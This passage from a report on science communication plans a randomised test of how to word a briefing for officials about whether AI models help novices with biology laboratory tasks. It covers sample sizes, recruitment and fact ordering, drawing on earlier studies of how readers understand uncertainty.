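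Their own experiment compared six versions of the summary about glasses, with 730 people in the United States and 497 in Norway. Some versions explained in plain language how sure the researchers were, and others did not mention it. Among Americans, 37 per cent of those who read the explanation understood how uncertain the benefit was, compared with 21 per cent of those who did not. In Norway the figures were 53 and 42 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

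Almost nobody could guess the margin of error, the range around the estimate, without seeing it, but 73 per cent of those who saw it misread it. Adding it to the plain explanation also undid much of the explanation's benefit. The share of readers who understood the overall uncertainty fell from 37 to 28 per cent in the United States and from 53 to 37 per cent in Norway, because more readers decided that the evidence was "very unsure". The range in line 2 of the briefing could have the same effect, even though it is written in words.

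Asking readers which version they preferred would not have revealed any of this. The plain explanation improved people's understanding, but they found it somewhat less helpful. Most participants, including 75 per cent of the Americans, felt they had made an informed decision.

A small test could compare four versions of the briefing, with either the trial or the trend first, and with or without the range. The main outcome would be the share of readers who answer the first two questions correctly. Secondary outcomes would be the two kinds of error, the answer about 1,000 years, and trust in the page. The tester could also ask which of the three options readers would choose, but should not score a version by how many choose safeguards, since the aim is to inform.

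The test needs about 120 people in each group to detect a gain as large as the American one, from 21 to 37 per cent, according to the usual formula for comparing two rates at 80 per cent power. Half of all readers see each order and half see the range, so the same 240 or so people can answer both questions. Holst and colleagues excluded a quarter of their American participants, for reasons such as failed attention checks, so the tester should recruit about 330. A ten-point gain like the Norwegian one would need nearly 400 people in each group. Testing a separate version for every possible change quickly becomes expensive. Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, recruited 2,099 Germans to compare eight versions of a summary about an invented tinnitus drug.

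Officials are much harder to recruit. Spohn and colleagues got replies from 0.7 per cent of the people they emailed, and at that rate, recruiting 330 officials would take about 47,000 emails. With only 20 officials per version, a test could reliably detect only gaps of about 40 points or more. It makes more sense to run the randomised test on an online panel and use officials only for the think-aloud readings. The panel is a reasonable guide to how officials would misread the briefing, since they make many of the same mistakes, but not to what they would decide.

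### Which fact should come first

No published study seems to have tested whether officials should hear the null result or the trend first in a briefing on AI uplift. The broader question of how to convey uncertainty to non-scientists also remains under-researched, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, which calls for studies of whether audiences understand the uncertainty.

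The briefing gives the trial first because it happened first. The danger is that a reader takes the second fact as a correction of the first and concludes that AI now works. The opposite order would need slightly different wording:

> Today's AI models score higher than those of mid-2025 on several written biology tests and may help novices more, but no trial has measured how much. In the only large trial, in summer 2025, 4 of 77 novices with AI completed three core laboratory tasks, compared with 5 of 76 with only the internet.

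Here the trial comes after the trend and could sound like a rebuttal of it. If readers treat the second fact as a correction, the randomised test should find more "imminent" errors with the trial first and more "safe" errors with the trend first. The briefer should decide beforehand which error would do more harm to this decision. If the test finds no difference, order could still matter, because with 120 people per order the interval around the difference would extend about 12 points either way.

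An official may be called away from a meeting after hearing only the first fact, so the safest opening puts the trial's inconclusive result and the improvement in models since then in one sentence: "The only large trial used AI models from 2025 and was too small to show whether they help novices, and models have improved since."
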